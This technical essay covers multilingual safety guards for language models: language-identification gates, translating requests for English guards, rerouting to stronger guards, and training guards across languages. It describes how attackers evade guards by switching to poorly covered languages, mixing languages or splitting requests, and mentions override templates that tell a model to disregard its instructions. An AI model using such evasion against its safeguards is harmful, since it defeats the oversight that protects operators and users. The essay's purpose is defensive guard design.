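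Closely related languages are hard to tell apart even in longer texts. OpenLID-v2 covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many Serbs write in Latin letters, and about half the web text it had labelled Bosnian was actually Serbian in Latin script. Fedorova and colleagues added Latin-script Serbian to version 3, which then recognised 54% of it in parliamentary speeches and 31% among Twitter users. GlotLID recognised 32% and 24%, respectively. Fedorova and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the errors on the speeches to ambiguous text. Another 22% or so occurred even though the text had clear signs of the right language.

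Names accounted for about 6% of those errors. A Serbian article about Croatia can look Croatian, and one short sentence was misidentified as Slovenian because it began with "Tome", which is a common Slovenian name as well as a Serbian word.

The right label for a dialect can be unclear. Of 2,043 lines in *CommonLID* with two conflicting human labels, 1,218 were labeled as two different kinds of Arabic. OpenLID-v3 merges eight Arabic dialects into a single label, which makes its output more reliable but less useful to an operator whose guard works well in Standard Arabic but poorly in a dialect.

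A gate can mishandle romanised text in two ways. An identifier whose Hindi examples are all in Devanagari may label romanised Hindi as another language written in Latin letters. Even if it correctly identifies the language as Hindi, the gate may still make the wrong decision, because the guards barely beat chance on romanised Hindi but might be acceptable on Hindi in Devanagari. F5's gate returns a two-letter language code, which doesn't specify the script. An allowed list should therefore have a separate entry for each combination of language and script.

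A programming tutor would often receive code, which isn't in any human language but may contain comments in one. F5's gate can label code separately, but this feature is off by default, and its patterns and keywords don't cover every programming language. Without such a label, a gate could mistake a student's code for almost any human language, and a strict gate might block it.

The most dangerous mistake for security is labelling an unsupported language as a supported one. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an older identifier to remove stray lines of English from their data, but it mistook five other languages for English so often that they had to exempt those languages. A gate using that identifier would have passed much of the text in those languages to a guard meant for English.

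### Labelling segments, and a "not sure" outcome

Labeling a whole message with one language hides code-switching. If a message has 100 words of English and 15 of Khmer, the label will probably be English, even if the request is in Khmer. A gate can instead split the message into sentences or other short segments, label each one, and treat the message as unsupported if any segment is in an unsupported language.

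Shorter segments make smaller insertions easier to catch, but their language is harder to identify, and each additional segment is another chance for a false flag. If a gate wrongly flags 1% of segments, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of messages with ten segments. F5's gate splits text into chunks of 128 tokens by default, which keeps these errors low but means it can miss a short passage in another language.

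The security company CrowdStrike leaves more of this choice to the operator. Under its *Prompt Rules*, a language counts as primary if it exceeds either a minimum number of words or a minimum share of the text. The gate can report shorter fragments as secondary languages. Users who code-switch therefore needn't be blocked over a borrowed phrase, but a harmful request can be just as short. Sending messages with secondary languages to another check would be safer than just recording them.

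A gate also needs a "not sure" outcome besides "supported" and "unsupported", because forcing a decision on two words of text produces many errors. One way is to return "not sure" unless two identifiers agree. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, and the combination had the lowest false positive rate on three general benchmarks. But the two never agreed on the Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, so the gate would have labeled every user "not sure".

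Agreement on the exact language is more than a gate requires. It could add up the probabilities of all the languages on its allowed list A,

P(A) = Σ pₖ for every k in A,

and accept the message if the total is high enough. With probabilities of 40% for Croatian, 35% for Bosnian and 25% for Serbian, no language reaches 50%, but the message is certainly acceptable if all three are on the list. The gain may be small with fastText models, because, as Fedorova and colleagues note, these tend to give one language a fairly high probability and all the others very low ones.

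For very short messages, the earlier conversation is often the best guide to the language. A "sim" after ten messages in Portuguese is almost certainly Portuguese. The gate should label recent messages together, so that a user can't keep a request in the "not sure" group by splitting it into short pieces.

### Block, translate, reroute or fix the answer's language

Blocking is the simplest response to a message in an unsupported language and the only one that doesn't depend on another model. But it denies service to everyone who writes in that language, whatever they ask.

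Translation lets an English guard check the message while the base model still receives the original. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, compared this approach with classifying toxic text directly in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when no direct classifier had been trained on similar data, but in only three of seven when one had. The comparison somewhat favours translation because there were more combinations than direct classifiers to choose from, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both methods used the same classifier.

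The benefit was greatest in languages with plenty of text, where a gate is least needed. Meta's researchers also found that chat models sometimes refused to translate toxic messages. Further training in translation reduced these refusals but could worsen detection in low-resource languages. A gate should treat such a refusal as a failed check rather than pass it to the guard as if it were the translation.

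A mistranslation can also hide the harm. If a gate's translator turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up, as one of the MultiJail translations did, the guard would approve the harmless translation and the base model would answer the original question. The chance of catching a harmful message is roughly the product of the chances that the gate flags it, the translation preserves the harm, and the guard recognises it. With invented values of 95%, 85% and 97%, the result is 78%.

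In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a complete system of this kind, which identifies the language, sends English text straight to a guard, and translates everything else first. They tested it on 500 English texts and their translations into 132 languages. Its accuracy was 97.2% in English but 70.4% across all the languages, and they traced low scores in several languages to bad translations. Llama Guard 3, which reads each language directly, was less accurate than the translating system in English (92.4%) and Hindi (72.8% against 85.0%), but more accurate in French (87.2% against 70.4%).

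Sending the message to a stronger guard avoids translation, if one exists that can judge the language. A long list of supported languages doesn't establish this, partly because the multilingual training data of such guards relies substantially on machine translation of English examples, as Sabadin and colleagues point out. The operator therefore has to test the stronger guard in the languages the ordinary guard handles badly. The operator can accept a slower and more expensive guard for this purpose because it handles only a small part of the traffic.

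The last option leaves the request alone and sets the language of the answer, so that the output filter can read it. NeuralTrust's *Language Validator* describes a gate that adds a short note to requests in other languages, asking the model to answer in the operator's chosen language. The model may not comply. Mukherjee and colleagues cite scores of 96% to 98% for GPT-4o on a test of answering in the right language. And because the gate checks only the language of the request, an English request for an answer in Catalan would get no note. Adding the note to every request would cover that case, but it would also rule out translation and language lessons.

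### A gate on 100,000 messages

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 messages, of which 2,000 are in unsupported languages, and 20 of those 2,000 are harmful. Its gate flags 95% of the messages in unsupported languages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Messages | Flagged by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported language, harmful | 20 | 19 |
| Unsupported language, harmless | 1,980 | 1,881 |
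| Supported language | 98,000 | 980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,880 |

The gate stops 2,880 messages, of which 19, or about one in 152, are harmful. If it blocks all of them, it turns away about 2,861 harmless messages (assuming the 980 in supported languages are all harmless). Two-thirds of these come from people writing in unsupported languages, who have 95% of their harmless messages blocked, compared with 1% for everyone else.

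Rerouting would send 2.9% of the traffic to a more expensive check. If that check replaces the ordinary guard for these messages and costs ten times as much per message, the total cost of filtering rises by about 26%. If it catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, the service stops about 15 harmful messages instead of 19, but blocks 143 harmless ones instead of 2,861.

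Even 19 is too high an estimate of what the gate adds, because the ordinary guard would have caught some of those messages and the base model would have refused others. If the guard catches 30% of harmful messages in these languages, it would have stopped six of the 20 without the gate.

When unsupported languages are rarer, a larger share of the gate's flags are mistakes. With 100 such messages instead of 2,000, the gate would flag 95 of them and 999 messages in supported languages, so more than nine flags in ten would be mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues cite an earlier identifier that typically scored an F1 of 98% on benchmarks. When it sorted real web pages, typically only 5% of the text it assigned to a language was in that language.

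An attacker may get through much more often than the 5% miss rate suggests, because an identifier tends to repeat the same mistake and its misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across languages. If one language makes up 5% of the unsupported messages and is always mislabeled as a related, supported language, the gate can catch 95% of unsupported messages overall and still miss every message in that language. Operators should measure the gate's miss rate separately for each language, as they would a guard's.

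### The allowed list and the gate on the answer

The allowed list should match the languages the guards cover effectively, not all the languages the base model can write. If the tutor's guards work only in English and Portuguese, adding Spanish because the model speaks it well would let users evade the guards by switching to Spanish, which the gate is meant to prevent.

Different filters in the same product may need different lists of allowed languages. AWS's list for its filter on customer-chosen topics includes 16 languages or scripts that are missing from its list for harmful content, and its filter for sensitive personal information supports only 17 languages. An operator who relied on all of these filters and copied the longest list would let through many messages in languages that some of the filters don't support.

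The language identifier should cover more languages than the allowed list, because unsupported languages need labels too. An identifier with 20 labels has no label for a 21st language, so text in that language gets either a wrong label or none. If the guard handles 80 languages well, a gate using this identifier would also fail to recognise most of the languages it should accept.

A gate that checks the language of requests can't stop a student from asking in English for a reply in Catalan, so a second gate has to check the answer's language against the list of languages the output guard supports. If the language isn't on the list, the gate can withhold the answer, have the model rewrite it in a supported language, or translate a copy for the guard to check and, if it passes, show the student the original Catalan.

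A service that shows answers as the model writes them has to hold back the opening text until there is enough to identify the language. F5's accuracy figures suggest holding back at least the first eleven tokens. The gate should also keep checking after that, because an answer can change language partway through.

### What vendors offer

Vendors sell or give away gates that differ in what they check and in how they handle text whose language they can't identify. Protect AI's open-source LLM Guard has one gate for requests and another for answers. According to its documentation, Protect AI's *Language Scanner*, the gate marks text as valid and gives it a risk score of zero if no language scores above the threshold. This prevents many needless blocks of short messages, but it also lets through text in languages the identifier doesn't recognise. The documentation gives the number of supported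 languages as 22 but lists 20.

| Gate | Languages the operator can set | Answers | Text it can't identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | Allowed list | Checks them | Labels it "unknown" |
| CrowdStrike | Allowed list or blocked list | Inspects them, but describes the language lists for requests | The operator can choose to ignore it |
| Protect AI | Allowed list | Checks them with a separate gate | Lets it through |
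| NeuralTrust | One preferred language | Asks the model to use that language | Lets it through |

Some language checks don't screen answers for languages the guards can't judge. Protect AI's *LanguageSame Scanner* checks whether the request and the answer are in the same language. It would pass a Spanish answer to a Spanish request even if neither guard could judge Spanish, and it would flag an ordinary translation. LiteLLM's *Javelin Guardrails* offers a language check that runs only before the model receives the request. NVIDIA's guardrails use language detection only to choose the language of the refusal message after a guard has blocked something.

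Makers of guards, such as AWS and Microsoft, warn about unlisted languages but mostly leave customers to decide what to let through. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice includes checking whether the content's language is on the supported list, a check that a gate would run on every message.

### Security and the people a gate turns away

No published study seems to have directly measured how much a language gate helps by sending the same language-switching attacks through a system with and without one. *X-Guard* comes closest. On 100 messages that each combined questions in several languages, half of them harmful, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. But the two systems use different guards, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the gate and the translation. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* lists translating requests before they reach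 the guard, and setting a separate threshold for each language, as untested ideas.

Results from routing for other purposes are mildly encouraging. *PolyRoute* (2026) tested a router that sends English requests to one model and everything else to a multilingual one. It correctly sent 313 of 322 non-English requests to the multilingual model. The other nine were all in Turkish, and the English model handled them correctly. But nobody in that test was trying to fool the router, and an English guard can't be expected to do as well on misrouted harmful requests.

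Without better evidence, rerouting is the more sensible default for a public service. Blocking might stop a few harmful messages that would get past a second guard, but it is certain to deny service to people who write in the blocked languages. Many of them can't switch to English as easily as an attacker with a translation tool. Blocking is easier to defend where one harmful answer could be catastrophic, or where the base model is so poor in a language that its answers would mislead people. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that models should openly decline languages they don't support, which is better than confidently giving nonsensical answers.

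If a service blocks a message because of its language, it should say so in a language the person can read. NVIDIA's standard refusal says only that the system can't respond, and it falls back to English when the message isn't in one of nine languages. Someone who asked a harmless question in Amharic would get an English sentence that doesn't mention language, and might reasonably conclude that the question itself was forbidden.

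## Giving the guard the same language coverage as the model

A language gate works around the coverage gap without narrowing it. To narrow it, developers have to make the guard reliable in more languages. They can train the guard on more languages, compare messages with known attacks by meaning, read the protected model's internal activity, or use a guard as capable as that model. Each method leaves some languages uncovered, and the added delay ranges from almost nothing to a second per message.

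### Harmful and harmless examples in every language

Translating a guard's training examples can help it catch far more jailbreak prompts. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors of jailbreak prompts and tested them in English and ten lower-resource languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. An ordinary detector had a recall of 47% when trained only on English examples and 97% when trained on translated examples in all eleven languages. The researchers' own detector did about as well, and when they left one language out of its training and tested it in that language, its F1 averaged 97.

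The guard would probably score lower on real traffic. The test had only 30 jailbreak prompts per language, from the same collection as the training prompts. Burmese had the lowest recall of the omitted languages, at 83% (25 of 30 prompts).

Translating only one kind of training example can also do harm. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only their harmful prompts, so the guard learned to treat other scripts as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

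To fix this, the developers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary. For example, they might pair a request about committing arson with one about investigating it. They translated both into 46 languages so that the guard could no longer infer the label from the script. The table shows the results for two sizes of the guard on a multilingual test.

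| Languages | Harmless flagged, 0.8 billion | Harmful missed, 0.8 billion | Harmless flagged, 4 billion | Harmful missed, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Other European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
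| Indian | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the fix only partial, partly because it compares these false positive rates with a 4.3% English rate from other tests. Judged against the English rate on the same test, the fix seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script, but it clearly failed for the languages in the last two rows. Those rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai, because the published averages fit a test in 17 languages where Hindi is the only Indian language and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

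The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 29% of the Indian and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45% in English. That explanation is weak because the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), and because a shortage of harmful examples should make a guard flag too little, not too much. Hindi and Thai both write many vowels as marks, which many tokenisers split in the wrong places, but it is only a guess that this matters here. A guard five times the size had much the same problem, so a larger model alone does not solve it.

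Training the guards took little computing time, at 8 hours for the small one and 31 for the larger one on two graphics processors. Checking the translations is harder. Some models refused to translate harmful prompts, and one refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless prompt. A model that checked whether translations kept their harmful meaning rejected 29 of 30 in Amharic, although manual review found them accurate. The developers therefore dropped this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so those languages have less quality control than the rest.

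The training data also contains little ordinary mixed-language or romanised writing. Every translated example is in a single language, and the instructions for Hindi required Devanagari and ruled out romanised text. The guard may therefore perform poorly on Hindi as many speakers type it.

### Thirteen training languages for a hundred

Translating and checking examples in every language is impractical, so in *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained the guard on labelled examples in 13 languages chosen to represent the rest. To choose them, they used XLM-R, an older model that had learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts in each language. They then used an algorithm to group languages with similar averages into eight clusters, and picked one or two languages with plenty of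 text from each.

The guard was tested in 11 lower-resource languages outside the 13 it was trained on. The larger version, with 560 million parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 in English. In the untrained languages, its average ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. In a separate experiment, a guard trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly better than one trained on Sindhi.

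The choice of training languages may matter less than the clustering suggests. On six languages from the Indian cluster, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard beat the Hindi-trained one by less than one point. A guard trained on both languages had the best average in each cluster, so variety also seems to help.

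The scores are weak evidence about false alarms. Three of the six test sets contain only harmful requests, so a guard could do well on them by flagging everything. Another set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Flagging everything in that set would give an F1 of 67, and the larger guard scored 78 in English and 69 in Thai.

The tests outside English also used machine translation. On culturally specific text written by people, the larger version of CREST scored 57 and the smaller one 69, while DuoGuard scored 77. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation quality limits what their results can establish.

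CREST runs more than ten times as fast as large guards, but it can't be expected to work in languages that XLM-R was not trained on, which include most of the world's languages. If the base model learned one of these, it would again understand a language that the guard does not, and more labelled examples in the original 13 languages would not fix this.

### Messages in several languages

CREST did well on the mixed prompts that Yoo and colleagues made by merging several translations of a request. All of these prompts are harmful, so F1 again converts directly into recall. The larger CREST caught about 86% of them, compared with 62% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 36% for DuoGuard. CREST's training data had no mixed prompts, so a guard can apparently learn to judge mixtures from examples in single languages. The test doesn't measure how often CREST would flag harmless mixtures.

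X-Guard translates messages before judging them. If its language detector recognises a message made up of questions in different languages, X-Guard translates each question separately. That probably contributed to its 83% accuracy on 100 such messages, but they all had the layout that the detector was built to recognise. Switching languages in the middle of a sentence is a different problem, which these messages did not test.

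X-Guard also can't judge text in a language that its translator handles badly. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that existing translators had been trained on little harmful text, so they trained one further on such text. On a standard measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, its score rose from 23 to 40 in languages it already supported and from 4 to only 19 in new ones. The translator accepts 132 languages but translates some of them poorly, which helps explain X-Guard's low accuracy outside English.

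### Comparing a request with known attacks

Alanova and colleagues wanted to avoid training a guard, so their filter blocks messages that are close in meaning to an English attack on its list. The table shows how well this closeness separates harmful messages from harmless ones, measured by AUC (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance).

| Test prompts | English | Translated into Russian, Chinese or Arabic |
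|---|---|---|
| Standard attack templates | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Prompts from the same dataset as the list | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Varied harmful requests | 0.72 | 0.66–0.70 |
| The most varied requests | 0.62 | 0.60–0.63 |

(Another set of results in the same paper puts the translated templates at only 0.85 to 0.88. The higher figures are more plausible, because the filter caught 79% to 88% of these templates while flagging at most about 1% of harmless prompts. For the lower figures to be right, nearly all the attacks it missed would have to score below nearly all the harmless prompts.)

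The large difference between the first and last rows comes more from the type of attack than from its language. Standard templates reuse the same few ideas, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions, so a new template is close to one on the list even in translation. When harmful requests are more varied, one may resemble nothing on the list, and a harmless question on the same subject may be just as close to the list's entries.

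Suppose the programming tutor's filter had an English list of ways to demand a full solution. It could catch the same demand in Spanish. But it might give a student who claimed to be a teacher checking an answer key no higher a score than one who asked an honest question about marking.

A high AUC can also hide poor performance at the threshold an operator would use. On Chinese translations, two models for comparing meaning had similar AUCs of 0.78 and 0.73, but with false positives limited to about 1%, the first caught 22% of attacks and the second 5%.

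The same threshold also doesn't suit every language, because translations tend to be slightly further from an English list than the English originals are. At one setting, the filter caught 98% of English attacks and 83% of Arabic ones, but flagged 80% of harmless English prompts and 46% of harmless Arabic ones. An operator therefore needs test messages in each language to set the threshold, even though the filter needs no training.

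The method is inexpensive, and adding a new attack means adding one entry to the list. Its language coverage depends on the model that compares meanings, and Alanova and colleagues tested only three languages besides English, all of which have plenty of text available. The method works best for catching translated copies of known attacks, alongside a guard that can judge new ones.

### Using what the model already understands

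Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a guard that uses the protected model's own processing. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a row of numbers that represents the text. In some layers, a sentence and its translation have similar representations. To find the best layer, the researchers computed

U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j,

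where eᵢ is the representation of English sentence i, lᵢ is that of its translation, and cos measures their similarity. If translations have an average similarity of 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.3, U is 0.5. A layer that represents every sentence in almost the same way has a U close to zero, even though its translations look very similar.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, U was highest at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues trained a small classifier on that layer's output, using 2,800 English examples translated into about half of 73 "languages" (53 natural languages and 20 ciphers). Its accuracy averaged 86% across the natural languages. On languages and ciphers absent from its training, it averaged 82%, compared with 75% for a version of PolyGuard retrained on the same languages as the classifier.

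Much of this advantage comes from test sets in which every prompt is harmful, where flagging more always raises the score. One guard in the comparison flagged almost nothing. It scored below 1% on nine of the sets and between 39% and 50% on the other four, so those four must also contain harmless text. PolyGuard's original version was slightly more accurate than OmniGuard on all four, averaging about 75% against 73%. OmniGuard's result is still good for a classifier that takes so few resources to train, but it doesn't show that OmniGuard is better at telling harmful text from harmless text.

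The method ties the guard's language coverage to the model's. OmniGuard generally detected harm well in the languages in which Llama could tell positive reviews from negative ones. The guard doesn't cover a language that the model doesn't understand at all, but the model can't give much useful help in that language either.

Languages that the model knows moderately well are more worrying. In Balani and Panda's tests, similar classifiers did far worse in Amharic than in English when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. Detectors that read internal activity also did little to stop Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attacks.

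OmniGuard adds almost no delay because its classifier uses internal representations that the model already produces. The classifier took 0.04 seconds to process a standard set of harmful prompts, while the separate guards took between 5 and 410 seconds. But the operator needs access to those representations. Companies that rent a commercial model over the internet normally don't have that access, so they can use OmniGuard only if the provider builds it in.

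### A guard as capable as the model

The principle of safety-capability parity from Wei and colleagues suggests that the guard should understand everything the model understands. The most direct way to achieve this is to use an equally capable model as the guard. In the 19-language test by Wang and colleagues, a classifier built on GPT-4o recognised harmful answers that weaker classifiers missed.

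Jiang and colleagues also tested several general models as guards, asking them only whether each prompt was safe or unsafe. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, which is possible because half the test prompts were harmless.

| Guard | Jailbreak prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 9% |
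| GPT-4o mini | 94.5% | 23% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 53% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28.5% | 1.5% |

The two most capable models missed almost no unsafe prompts in any of the eleven languages, but they would have blocked many honest users. A written policy might have reduced these false alarms, as the models were given no definition of "unsafe". Newer models have since replaced both and might also do better. The specialised detector that Jiang and colleagues trained flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same collection.

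A full-size model is an expensive way to check every message. The judge that Maiorano ran on GPT-4.1 added about 1.5 seconds to each one. An operator can instead have a small guard read everything and send only doubtful cases to the large one. If the small guard costs s per message, the large one costs L, and the large one reads a share q of messages, the average cost is

C = s + qL.

The same formula gives the average delay if s and L are times instead of costs. No published study seems to compare the two arrangements across languages, so the figures in this example are invented. The small guard costs 1 unit and takes 0.03 seconds. The large one costs 40 units, takes 1 second and catches 98% of the harmful messages it reads. The small guard treats 95% of harmful English messages as doubtful, but only 30% of those in language X.

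| Messages the large guard reads | Share of traffic | Cost per message | Average delay | Harmful caught, English | Harmful caught, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 40 | 1.00 s | 98% | 98% |
| Doubtful ones | 5% | 3 | 0.08 s | 93% | 29% |
| Doubtful ones and everything in X | 7% | 3.8 | 0.10 s | 93% | 98% |

Sending the large guard only the messages that the small guard is unsure about saves over 90% of the cost, but it fails in language X because the small guard is often confident when it is wrong. The messages it confidently misjudges never reach the large guard, however well that guard handles X. Sending every message in X to the large guard fixes this for little extra money, provided the gate recognises X. However, speakers of X then wait an extra second for every answer, and all their messages are exposed to the large guard's false alarms.

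*HaloGuard 1.0* proposes a similar arrangement, in which the 0.8-billion-parameter guard checks everything and the larger one reviews uncertain cases. This would help little in Hindi, because the larger guard also flags about 61% of harmless prompts. A second guard has to be better in the languages where the first is weak, and a larger model with the same training may not be.

Cunningham and colleagues built a system for Anthropic in which the first check reads the model's internal activity, as OmniGuard does. This system is better evidence that two stages can work, but it does not show that they work in every language.

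### Short lists and open services

If the system supports only a short, known list of languages, the best choice is probably a small guard trained on matched harmful and harmless examples in each one. The programming tutor would need examples in English, Portuguese, and mixtures of the two, along with tests written by people who speak those languages. Checking the data takes work, but the school can test every language it supports, and the guard stays fast and inexpensive to run.

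A public service open to any language can't prepare examples in all of them. If the operator runs its own model, a classifier on the model's internal activity is a sensible first check. Doubtful cases, and languages where the classifier tests badly, should go to a guard about as capable as the model. An operator that rents its model can use a small multilingual guard as the first check instead, but it should send text in any language where that guard hasn't passed a test to the more capable one. If a wrong answer could be catastrophic, the capable guard should check everything, despite the cost and delay.
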